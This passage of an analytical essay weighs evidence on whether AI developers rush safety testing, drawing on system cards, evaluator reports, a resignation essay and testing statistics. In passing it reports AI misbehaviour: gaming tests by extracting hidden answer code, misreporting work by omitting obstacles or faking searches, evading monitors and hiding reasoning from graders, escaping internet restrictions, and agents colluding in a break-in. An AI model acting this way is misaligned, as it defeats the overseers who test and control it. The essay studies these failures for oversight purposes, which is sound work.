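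Critics replied that the second reason is circular, because Anthropic looked for misaligned goals with the help of the model it was investigating. They also objected that Claude models had done much of the evaluation with little human supervision, while outside testers had only days. The card also reports that Opus 4.6 had become better at completing suspicious side tasks without automated monitors noticing, which strengthens the critics' case.

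The circularity is only partial, though. Some of the evidence about the model's behaviour came from staff who used it in their work, customers in a pilot programme and outside testers. Altered grading code would not have changed what those people saw. Even some critics of the process thought the release itself was probably fine.

A more ordinary danger is that the model introduced a bug by mistake and nobody caught it. Neither of Anthropic's reasons addresses this, since a model can make such a mistake without having a hidden goal. Human engineers introduce bugs too, but time pressure makes a colleague less likely to check the fix carefully.

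The section is good evidence that staff were short of time during at least part of the testing. It doesn't identify which tests were affected, how much time staff lacked or what set the schedule, so it can't establish that a public deadline was responsible.

In the introduction to the same card, Anthropic calls its safety evaluation "the most comprehensive we have yet attempted". A comprehensive evaluation can still be done under time pressure, because staff may have little time for each part. For example, if a team runs 60 tests in 15 days for one model and 100 tests in 20 days for the next, the second evaluation is longer and broader, but the team has to finish five tests a day instead of four. If the launch date stays fixed, adding tests can even cause the time pressure. Anthropic had added several new and more complex safeguard tests to this card because models were nearing the maximum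 score on the old ones, and new tests usually need more debugging.

Companies sometimes mention speed outside the system card as well. In its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic explains that it tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly". The safeguards redirect queries on some topics to a less capable model, and Anthropic accepted that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. In this case, releasing quickly meant some unnecessary interruptions for users. Stricter safeguards are a sensible way to compensate for limited time when the danger is misuse, but they offer less protection against a model that misbehaves on its own.

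### Earlier checkpoints, missing tests and staff judgement

Near the start of the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic states that results come from the final model unless it specifies otherwise, so the exceptions are where to look for signs of rushed work. Anthropic ran human trials and expert red teaming on an earlier checkpoint, but this exception is mild because it compared that checkpoint with the released model. For many dangerous-capability tests, Anthropic also reports the highest score from any checkpoint, which is cautious because a worrying result still counts even if the final model scores lower.

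UK AISI tested an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would be a stronger sign of rushed work if nobody repeated the test on the final version. SecureBio planned to retest the released version of GPT-5.5. This counts as a postponed test, and the most relevant result was not yet available when OpenAI wrote its system card.

Tests can be missing for reasons other than time. Apollo Research, for instance, decided not to formally assess Opus 4.6. Sometimes the developer's own rules call for fewer tests. Twelve days after Opus 4.6, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.6 with what its policy calls a preliminary assessment. Anthropic tested one helpful-only version instead of several, and the card's biology section lists no human trials or expert red teaming. Anthropic describes the alignment tests as "somewhat less extensive" than those for Opus 4.6.

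Anthropic's reason for the lighter assessment was that Sonnet 4.6 did not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, so the company could rely partly on its conclusions about the stronger Opus 4.6. This is plausible, since Sonnet 4.6 scored at or below Opus 4.6 on the automated tests for catastrophic risks. But it crossed most of the thresholds that Anthropic uses as early warnings of automated AI research. A lighter assessment under a published rule is weak evidence of haste, though such a rule makes it easier to release models in quick succession.

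Reporting rules also change between cards. Under the policy in force by May 2026, Anthropic does not necessarily write a new risk report for every model, and the system card mainly covers how the new model changes the previous assessment. A reader who finds an analysis missing from a later card can check whether it has moved to another document.

Anthropic surveyed staff about Opus 4.6 because test scores could no longer show whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher. None of the 16 employees surveyed thought it could with the tools available then or in the near future, but some thought it already could with sufficiently powerful tools. The answer depended on which tools were assumed, and the sample was small and made up of employees with a stake in the model their company sells.

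Better tests might have reduced the need for a survey, but it isn't clear that lack of time kept Anthropic from building them. It had faced the same difficulty with Opus 4.5 about ten weeks earlier, so it had some warning. Ten weeks may not be long enough to build a reliable test of research work that takes months, and perhaps nobody knows how to build one yet.

### Late and missing cards

Three well-known cases from 2025 involve three different companies.

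- **Gemini 2.5 Pro.** Google made the model available in late March and published a model card about three weeks later. It explained that the release was experimental, that it had already done safety testing, and that a card would come with general availability.
- **GPT-4.1.** OpenAI released this model in April without a system card. A spokesperson said that it was not a frontier model and so would not get a separate one.
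- **Grok 4.** xAI released the model in July and published a card about six weeks later, in August. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, said in the meantime that it had tested for dangerous capabilities. That answered the accusation that xAI had done no such tests, but it didn't explain why the results were late.

Google's explanation is weak on safety grounds, because people can misuse an experimental model as soon as they have access to it. OpenAI's has more merit, since a model that is no more capable than its predecessors probably adds less risk. But Anthropic gave the same reason for testing Sonnet 4.6 less, and still published a card of more than 130 pages. A company whose model is behind the frontier can justify a shorter card, but it can still publish one. xAI could hardly have used this excuse, because it promoted Grok 4 as the most intelligent model in the world.

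None of the three cases shows that testing was short. A company may finish its tests before launch and write them up slowly, or it may still be testing after customers have the model. The test dates would show which happened, but cards often omit them. Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 is easier to interpret. It came out on 10 February, five days after the model, but the card published at launch describes the report as already prepared, which would mean that only its publication was late.

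A card can also be published on time but incomplete. OpenAI published its GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September 2026 and revised the alignment section six days later. It clarified which tests staff had built after training and added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. These caveats would have been useful on launch day. Staff may have run out of time to write them, or may have added them in response to readers' questions. The change log shows what OpenAI added, but not which explanation is correct.

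### The cards of November 2026

More recent cards have come out promptly. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November, the day the company released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). None of the seven findings at the start of the card, which Mowshowitz (2026) goes through in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, concerns a shortage of time.

OpenAI noticed that the models had become easier to jailbreak and adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse, so it had time for at least one repair. Mowshowitz considers the problem only partly fixed. OpenAI also released the models knowing that they were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. It may have lacked the time to fix the remaining faults, or it may have judged them tolerable.

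Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Mowshowitz had reviewed its system card by 11 November, so the card came out at launch or within two days. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers many topics but has no heading about time pressure. The clearest sign of possible haste in the review is Anthropic's use of judgement to make decisions about risk thresholds. Mowshowitz calls these decisions "a function of vibes", though he thinks they are usually good. He disagrees with the decision that Fable 5.2 does not reach the threshold for automated research, partly because METR had just estimated that AI was making research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast.

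The card also describes a biology exercise in which teams reported "significant operational issues" with the products and tools they used. It would be useful to know whether Anthropic had time to fix these problems and repeat the exercise. The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), mentions prerelease testing, but its examples include software migrations and problems in black hole physics. These examples show what the model can do and don't replace details of the safety tests.

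These highlights and headings don't show whether either card mentions time limits. Anthropic put its statement about Opus 4.6 on page 15, at the end of its conclusions about the release, and left it out of the abstract. A reader should search the full text for terms such as "time", "preliminary", "earlier snapshot" and "future work", then read the change log and the sections on outside testing. The same search applies to Google's Gemini 4 cards, though after Gemini 2.5 Pro it makes sense to check first when Google published each one.

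### How to read silence

A developer that doesn't mention time pressure may have had plenty of time, or it may have chosen not to discuss the subject. For example, the contents lists of Anthropic's cards for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 have no section on time pressure. But in the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic had described its growing reliance on its own models as a structural problem, which was unlikely to disappear in the twelve days before Sonnet 4.6. The Opus 4.8 card also has a section called "Claude's review of this assessment", which suggests that the reliance continued. The missing heading is therefore poor evidence that the problem had gone away.

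A system card that doesn't mention rushed testing is more reassuring if the developer usually admits to rushing. Suppose two companies each release 40 models and rush the testing of 20. The first admits this for 16 of the rushed models, and the second for only one. Neither claims to have rushed when it hadn't.

| | Rushed and admitted | Rushed and silent | Not rushed | Share of silent cards that hide a rush |
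|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid company | 16 | 4 | 20 | 4 of 24, or 17% |
| Guarded company | 1 | 19 | 20 | 19 of 39, or 49% |

The numbers are invented, but they show why counting admissions ranks developers wrongly. The candid company looks sixteen times worse, although both companies rushed equally often. If the candid company doesn't admit to rushing, that is fairly good evidence that it didn't rush, but the same silence from the guarded company barely changes the chance that it rushed from the original one in two.

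A simple count of worrying statements also includes admissions that have nothing to do with time. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. This would count against Anthropic, while a company that published no risk assessment would have no such statement to count.

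Comparing each card with the same developer's previous card for a similar model is more informative. If a test has disappeared, the developer should be able to explain whether it found the test no longer useful, moved it to another document or ran out of time. If the developer gives no explanation, the outside testers' own reports are the next place to look.

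## Weighing accounts from evaluators and staff

People who tested a model know things that its system card may leave out, such as which experiments they dropped and whether anyone asked for more time. But outside evaluators need companies to keep giving them access, and employees have jobs and shares to protect and confidentiality agreements to keep. Before relying on an account, a reader should ask what the speaker was in a position to see, what they could gain or lose by speaking, and whether any document supports them. The reader should also ask what the speaker blames, because a tester can be right that a week was too short without knowing why the company allowed only a week.

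### METR's stated limits

According to *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for evaluating models. But companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens (free use of their models), which it also uses for research and engineering. An offended company could therefore disrupt much more than one evaluation. Because complaining is risky, METR's complaints are more believable and its silence is less informative. METR can also benefit from mentioning a lack of time, since this helps explain weak results and supports the case for deeper access.

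METR was most direct about time in its report on o3, where it stressed how short its three weeks of testing were. It also noted that it had used simple scaffolds and expected more elicitation to raise the model's scores. OpenAI's own figure supports the claim about length. The claim about scores is harder to confirm, but it is specific enough to check by testing the released model for longer. METR did not explain why it had only three weeks.

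METR had about as long with GPT-5. Its main reservation about timing concerned internal use, so another month of testing before the public release would not have resolved it.

Cheating spoiled METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, even though METR reported no shortage of time and OpenAI gave it a "railfree" version of the model and access to the model's raw reasoning. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks. The remaining data gave an estimate of 71 hours for the length of task the model could complete, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

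METR notes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. With a few more weeks, staff could perhaps have rewritten the tasks and repeated the runs, so lack of time may have been part of the problem. That is a guess, however, and METR did not make this complaint itself. METR used the long-term trend in AI capabilities and benchmark scores shared by OpenAI to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. This conclusion may well be right, but it is less independent than one based on METR's own measurements.

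METR did this work under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential material, and it says it did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. If OpenAI regarded access dates as confidential, METR might not have been free to discuss them, which is another reason not to assume it had enough time.

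METR also evaluates some models after release without the developer's involvement, as it did with DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. It can write more freely about these evaluations, but they come too late to show how much time anyone had for testing before release.

### Apollo Research's decision on Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic, Apollo thought that learning much about the model's alignment would require substantial further experiments, which would take too long to develop. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, instead emphasises evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, and criticises Anthropic for treating the outcome as "a procedural footnote".

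These explanations are compatible. Suppose a tester puts a model in a simulated office where it could secretly copy confidential files. If the model remarks that the office looks fake and then behaves well, the tester learns little about what it would do in a real one. The tester needs a more convincing office, which takes time to build. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint 12 days before the release, which probably left no time for the extra work that evaluation awareness created.

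The report that Apollo Research reached no conclusion is credible. Apollo Research is a named evaluator, the system card records its decision, and Anthropic had little to gain from disclosing it. The explanation, however, appears in a document Anthropic published. Apollo Research also has an interest, because the episode supports its later argument that evaluators should work inside companies throughout development. But it gave up the chance to publish a finding on a prominent model, which it is very unlikely to have done just to support that argument.

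Among these accounts, this is the clearest case of an assessment being dropped entirely for lack of time. A longer window might not have produced a useful result, because Apollo Research could have spent two months building experiments that the model still recognised as tests. The account doesn't establish that Anthropic refused to wait. Apollo Research may never have asked for a delay, or its staff may have had other commitments.

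The missing assessment doesn't prove that the release was a mistake, either. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thought Anthropic was right to release the model with the safeguards it chose. He worried more about the future, because he thought Anthropic's process was breaking down and was not on track to give reliable answers for Opus 5.

A vaguer account concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, which outsiders tested on "fairly short notice". Notice matters separately from the length of access. Even if the testing window is only a week, an evaluator who hears about it a month ahead can reserve staff and write new tasks, rather than use whatever is ready the day before. The phrase is consistent with UK AISI's window of less than a week, but it is too vague to show how much warning the testers had, and it doesn't explain why they didn't get more.

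### The unnamed testers of April 2025

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time from months to days. The report was based on interviews with eight people familiar with the process. According to *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, The Decoder's summary of the report, GPT-4 was tested for six months, while o3's testers had only days. People involved also complained that tests were less thorough and that they had too few resources.

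City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* repeats a remark by someone who was testing for OpenAI at the time: "This is when we should be more cautious, not less". A current tester has direct knowledge and good reason to stay anonymous, since OpenAI could end their access or their contract. But anonymity makes the account harder to assess, because readers can't tell whether the tester saw the whole programme or only a small part of it, or whether they had a grievance. Eight sources are better than one, although eight people from the same team might share the same partial view.

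The most informative detail is that testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only two months into the work, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*. The programme lasted six months, so OpenAI still had about four months to respond. If the same discovery had taken as long with o3, testers with a one-week window would have missed it.

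However, testers in 2025 could reuse tests built for GPT-4 and later models, and look first for the dangers that earlier testers had found. This can make a search much faster than the first one, but it can also make it worse at finding a danger that nobody has seen before.

The comparison between six months and a few days may also be uneven. Six months seems to be the length of the whole testing programme for GPT-4, whereas "days" is the time some individual testers had with o3. At least one tester, METR, had three weeks with o3. The testers who described having only days could still be right about their own experience, but their accounts don't show that testing as a whole became 20 or 30 times shorter.

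OpenAI told the newspaper that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automated tests, and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The company has an interest in defending its process, but its reply is useful because it narrows the disagreement. Both sides accept that testing became quicker but disagree about whether it became less thorough.

Automation is a reasonable explanation for some of the reduction, but it doesn't address the complaint about resources. To judge OpenAI's claim properly, an outsider would need to know which of GPT-4's tests the company had automated for o3 and which it had dropped.

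### David Robinson's resignation essay

David Robinson's account is much easier to assess because he is named and his job is known. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its Preparedness Framework (the company's policy on severe risks) and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. He resigned around the start of October 2026 and explained why in an essay in *The Atlantic*. According to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thinks is necessary.

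Overseeing 12 reports gave Robinson a basis for comparison that most outside testers lack. He would probably have noticed if results arrived late or if there was nothing to put in a planned section. He was less well placed to judge whether a biology test was deep enough. Josh Marshall writes in Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* that Robinson is not a programmer or data scientist and that he led the people who turned technical work into public documentation.

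Robinson's central criticism is of "iterative deployment", OpenAI's name for releasing systems and strengthening their safeguards as problems emerge. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures are growing in scale as systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). A company can apologise for a mistake with an ordinary product that affects a few customers and then fix it, but Robinson argues that a developer might not get a second chance with an advanced AI system.

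Robinson's main examples are the Hugging Face break-in and an incident in which a model still in training got round restrictions on its internet access. In the second, the monitoring system alerted staff but did not shut the model down as it was designed to. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) describes both. Haste may have contributed to these serious failures, but neither concerns testing before a public release, and a longer testing window before launch would not have prevented them. The evidence that launches themselves were rushed is mostly Robinson's own testimony.

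He gave a little more detail in an interview with *Business Insider*. According to IT之家's *原OpenAI安全负责人戴维·罗宾逊“炮轰”老东家* (2026), he compared the work to a ballet in which every department's contribution came together at once, and described the process as full of adrenaline. If many teams must finish at the same moment, one late team can leave the others less time. But Robinson was describing the atmosphere before a launch, and he gave no example there of a test that OpenAI had shortened.

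Some readers questioned his motives. 爱范儿 reports that many commenters on the forum Hacker News were sceptical, and that one person online wanted everyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience to disclose how much stock they hold and how much they have sold. That would be useful to know, but it wouldn't do much to establish whether their criticism is true. An employee who still owns shares loses money if his criticism damages the company. Selling the shares removes that risk, but it doesn't make his criticism false.

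Marshall notes that Robinson came from policy circles outside Silicon Valley and joined OpenAI in 2023 sceptical of claims about catastrophic risk. Robinson changed his mind after seeing the work from the inside, which makes him more credible than someone who arrived already convinced. But Marshall also suspects that Robinson absorbed some of the company's assumptions.

Robinson doesn't seem to be alone in his concern about speed. Hundreds of OpenAI employees signed an open letter in July 2026 asking governments to regulate AI and slow its development, according to IT之家. The letter makes it less likely that his essay reflects only a personal grievance, although a signer can want slower development without thinking any particular test was too short.

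Staff who disclose details may also lose their jobs. In early October, OpenAI confirmed that it had parted ways with three employees for mishandling sensitive information, and 爱范儿 describes them as alignment or safety researchers. OpenAI says they broke its policies, and Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch reported no connection with Robinson's resignation. Even so, other employees may now be more reluctant to discuss test schedules, since general criticism is safer for them than naming a model and a date.

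OpenAI replied to Robinson that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. The training pause in August is evidence for this. Dupré (2026) reported the pause in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*, along with the company's statement at the time that it was slowing releases too. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* that OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in the same week as Robinson's essay, after the model failed the company's own safety tests.

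The cancelled launch is good evidence that testers at OpenAI can stop a release. It doesn't refute Robinson, because a company can act on the faults it finds and still give its testers too little time to find others. OpenAI also said it was working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models, but neither measure guarantees a longer test before the next launch.

### Dates, rivals and the pace of releases

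None of these accounts blames an announced capability deadline. In the table, "supporting evidence" means evidence from someone other than the speaker.

| Account | Speaker | Supporting evidence | What the speaker blames |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on o3 | Named evaluator | OpenAI's figure of 15 days | No cause given for the short window |
| METR on GPT-5 | Named evaluator | OpenAI confirms that the work spanned three weeks | Access that comes too late in development |
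| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Named evaluator, with OpenAI's approval | None on time, since METR reports no shortage | Cheating by the model |
| Apollo Research on Claude Opus 4.6 | Named evaluator, as reported by Anthropic | Access dates shortly before release | The time needed for new experiments |
| *Financial Times*, April 2025 | Eight unnamed people | OpenAI accepts that testing became quicker | Competition with Google, Meta and xAI |
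| Robinson, October 2026 | Named former employee | OpenAI's frequent releases; no document on shortened tests | The pace of launches and the company's culture |

The effects of competition and announced dates can be hard to separate. A company that fears a rival may promise a model by June, and its staff may then feel that they are racing the rival even though the promise is what prevents a delay. The company may instead set a private launch date for the same reason, and testers would have the same short window.

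Outside evaluators usually know little about why a deadline was set. If a company asks for results by Friday, the evaluator knows the due date, but not whether the company chose it because of a conference, a competitor or a promise to investors. Evaluators' accounts are therefore more reliable about what they couldn't finish than about the reason for the deadline. Managers who plan releases know more about the reason, but they have more to lose by discussing it.

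Staff might also complain about pace at a company with no important deadlines. Suppose it releases a model every two months and postpones a launch whenever training runs late. Staff might still feel constantly rushed, because work on the next model starts before they have recovered from the last one. Fewer releases or more testers might help them a lot, but removing a public deadline would not.

Accounts of a particular launch, such as those from staff about GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, may be more useful than general ones because a reader can compare them with that launch's schedule. The best testimony would describe a request for more testing time and its refusal. For example, an evaluator might have asked on 3 March for another week to repeat a failed test, and received an email saying that the 10 March launch could not move because the chief executive had already announced it. That account would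 identify the test, the extra time it needed and the reason for the refusal, and others could check it against the email.

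## Estimating what a shorter test misses

Few evaluators can give an account that precise, but a reader can still roughly estimate what testers would have found with more time. The number of problems missed is rarely proportional to the number of days lost, because testers find nothing while they are setting up, then usually find the obvious problems quickly and the rest more and more slowly. Losing a day therefore means missing many more problems in some tests than in others.

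### A formula from software testing

Software engineers use the Goel–Okumoto model to describe how the number of faults found in a program grows during testing. In the model, testers find faults at a rate proportional to the number still hidden. Suppose a program has 100 faults and testers find about 14% of the remaining ones each day. They find 14 on the first day, 12 on the second and 10 on the third, so progress slows even though they work just as hard.

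*A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) gives the expected number of faults found by time t as N(1 − e^(−φt)), where N is the expected total and φ is the discovery rate for each fault. For an AI test, it is more useful to work with the share of problems found and to start the clock after set-up. If b is the discovery rate and s is the number of set-up days, the expected share of findable problems found by day T is:

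1 − e^(−b(T − s))

The share is zero until day s. A findable problem is one that the team would find if it could test indefinitely.

The values in this table are invented. Set-up takes three days, and b is 0.15 per day, which matches the 14% in the example above. The last column doubles b to show the effect automation might have.

| Length of test | Share found, b = 0.15 | Share found, b = 0.30 |
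|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0% | 0% |
| 7 days | 45% | 70% |
| 10 days | 65% | 88% |
| 20 days | 92% | 99% |

Cutting the test from 20 days to seven removes 65% of the calendar time and about half of the findings. The share of problems that go undetected and reach users rises from 8% to 55%, about a sevenfold increase.

Cutting the same number of days also lowers the share found more in a short test than in a long one. Going from 20 days to 17 lowers it by about four percentage points, whereas going from seven days to four lowers it by 31. Recent outside tests whose length has been stated gave testers ten days or less, so losing a few days could matter a great deal.

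Doubling the discovery rate recovers about half of what the seven-day test loses. To match the 20-day result in seven days, b would have to be more than four times as high. A faster search doesn't help in a three-day test unless the team also shortens the set-up.

### Where the formula fails for AI models

The least realistic assumption is that all problems are equally easy to find. Suppose instead that 80 problems are easy (b = 0.3) and 20 are hard (b = 0.02), again with invented values. After seven days, testers have found about 57 of the 100 problems, but only one or two of the hard ones. After 20 days they have found 85, and nearly all of the remaining 15 are hard. A team that counted its findings would think it was almost finished. If the hard problems are the dangerous ones, as with the GPT-4 capabilities that took testers two months to find, the number of problems found is a poor measure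 of safety.

The problems also have to stay the same during the test. According to *Modelling Open-Source Software Reliability Incorporating Swarm Intelligence-Based Techniques* (2024), Goel and Okumoto assumed that engineers fix each fault as soon as it causes a failure and introduce no new ones. This is too optimistic even for ordinary software. Gokhale, Lyu and Trivedi warn in *Incorporating Fault Debugging Activities Into Software Reliability Models* (2006) that assuming instant and perfect repair tends to make estimates of the remaining faults too low.

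Further training can create or worsen problems in an AI model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports this for unauthorised communication between agents. If a new checkpoint arrives at the end of the fifth day of a seven-day test, testers have two days to look for new problems. With b at 0.15, they find 26% of them, or none if setting up the checkpoint takes both days.

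Tests can also find a problem without showing how serious it could get, and the formula would still count that problem as found. For example, Anthropic had described mild forms of recklessness in its system cards before a series of cybersecurity incidents in which Claude behaved worse.

Even the shape of the curve is uncertain. Testers may be able to reach some faults only after finding others. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (2009) describes an S-shaped alternative, in which findings start slowly, speed up and then level off. Analysts generally see this shape when they count calendar time. The share found after t working days is 1 − (1 + φt)e^(−φt). With φ at 0.25 and the same three days of set-up, the S-shaped curve gives almost the same result as the original at 20 days, but 26% rather than 45% at seven days.

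A short test gives little help in choosing between the curves. In *An Executable Audit of Software Reliability Growth Models*, Huynh (2026) fitted a curve to 14 days of an IBM failure history. The curve got steeper throughout those days, as if failures were arriving faster and faster. When Huynh extended the same curve to 21 days, it began to flatten just after day 14. Huynh warns that a bend beyond the data is not evidence that the real failures slowed down. A curve fitted to a week of testing is therefore not a reliable way to judge whether that week was enough.

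The percentages are not estimates for any real model, but the formula is still useful for comparing possible explanations. A reader can try several values of s and b and see whether the conclusion holds.

### The limit on rare failures

Even a test that runs smoothly can be too small to reveal a rare failure. If a model fails in a fraction p of its runs and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. After no failures, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that brings this chance down to 5%. This bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* explains for small medical trials. For more than about 30 runs, it is close to 3/n.

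After 3,000 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. If people then use the model 10 million times, the test result is compatible with as many as 10,000 failures. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10 million would take about 30 million runs without a failure.

Small tests of a single task are even less informative. If METR's six runs of a task show no failures, the exact formula still gives an upper bound of 39% on that task's failure rate.

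The bound also holds only if the runs resemble real use and someone notices every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thoroughly anyone looked for harmful events when a report says there were none. If an automated grader notices only half of the failures, the bound doubles to about 6/n.

Better statistics can partly make up for a small number of runs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activity so that it produces harmful answers more often. They sample from this unsafe version and correct for how unlikely each answer would be from the original. With 500 samples they can estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 runs of the original with no harmful answers would only give an upper bound of 6 in 1,000.

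Their method estimates the risk for a given prompt, so testers still need to find the prompts that matter. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address this by using the riskiest prompts in a small sample to forecast the highest risk from any prompt in a much larger one. They also point out that very low risks on individual prompts can add up when a model answers enough prompts.

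### The case for automation

If computers can do more of the searching, a short test may find as much as a long one used to. The best-documented attempt is Deployment Simulation, which OpenAI uses to preview how a model will behave after release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) argues that the method's coverage grows with computing power rather than with the manual work of writing more tests. The method also reuses old conversations and graders, which should shorten set-up once the system exists.

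*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to predict how a model will behave after release. The researchers take real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model writes the next reply. The researchers use an automated audit to look for new kinds of misbehaviour and another model to grade the replies for known kinds. After release, they repeat the measurements on real traffic to check their predictions. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series models and tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, including sexual content, fabricated facts and lying about tools.

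The method's most prominent result, 92%, is how often the simulation correctly predicted whether a type of misbehaviour would become more or less common. It is not the share of problems the method catches. The researchers counted only disallowed content, such as hate or extremism, and only cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got 12 of these 13 cases right, while OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, got seven right. When smaller changes were included, the simulation got 20 of 27 cases right and the existing tests got 16.

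A prediction can count as correct and still be far too low. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted that extremist content would rise to 1.3 cases per 100,000 replies, but it rose to 4.6.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which engineers may be able to fix. Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. But it did better in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially, and developers most need to know about those changes.

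The evidence that the audit can catch new problems is encouraging but limited to one fairly common behaviour, calculator hacking. The audit would have caught it before GPT-5.1's release, but the researchers only established this afterwards.

Simulated conversations can also be harder for a model to recognise as tests, an advantage that extra days of testing might not provide. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, about the same share as for real conversations, but almost 100% of conventional tests. Building a setting that a model doesn't recognise as a test is the kind of work Apollo Research had no time for with Opus 4.6.

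By September 2026, OpenAI was also using the approach on long coding work. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for GPT-6 Astra and new rounds of automated red teaming. So automation has made testing less dependent on staff time, at least at OpenAI.

Outsiders benefit less because the most useful conversations are private. When Williams and colleagues used 100,000 public conversations with older ChatGPT models, their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. That is accurate enough to help an evaluator who has only a week. But OpenAI found that accuracy fell most for technical misbehaviour and for models acting as agents, where outside testers now do much of their work.

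### What automation can't speed up

OpenAI calls Deployment Simulation "a complement to, not a replacement for" red teaming and other targeted tests. It doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure just below that rate could happen about 50 times in 10 million messages. That is tolerable if the failure is a rude reply, but not if it is working instructions for a weapon.

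More computing power lowers this limit only slowly. Böhme and Falk (2020) studied programs that search for software bugs by trying huge numbers of inputs in *Fuzzing*. Twice as many machines found the known bugs in half the time, but finding each additional new bug within a day could require doubling the machines again. If AI testing is similar, automation mostly raises the discovery rate for easy problems. In the earlier example with 80 easy and 20 hard problems, doubling b for the easy ones alone raises the seven-day total from 57 to 74, but the testers still find only one or two of the hard ones.

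Automated graders can also miss misalignment. The graders in OpenAI's study detect it partly by reading the model's reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information there. Anthropic used a model to debug that model's own tests, which is another way automation could hide a fault.

Other problems appear only over time or under particular conditions. The ChatGPT simulation covers a single reply, so it can't show a model gradually exceeding its instructions during a task that lasts days. Simulating the coding tools helps, but old tasks may not test abilities that only the new model has.

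A million simulated conversations with single agents could completely miss what agents do in groups. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists collusion and cascading errors among the risks that can be entirely absent when testers examine one agent at a time. In the Hugging Face break-in, agents working together reached milestones that they probably could not have reached alone, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

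Expert probing is also hard to compress, because a biologist who gets a suspicious answer has to check it before asking a better question.

Anthropic's testing of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, illustrates the limits of running tests in parallel. Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test the model's alignment before staff could use it in agentic tools. According to *Section 4a*, an online summary of the system card, a team from several departments ran about 12 sets of tests at once. They found no coherent misaligned goals, but they missed the most concerning behaviours. Testers who have only one day can't observe what a model does on the second day of a task, however many of them work at once.

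## Evidence from government programmes with public dates

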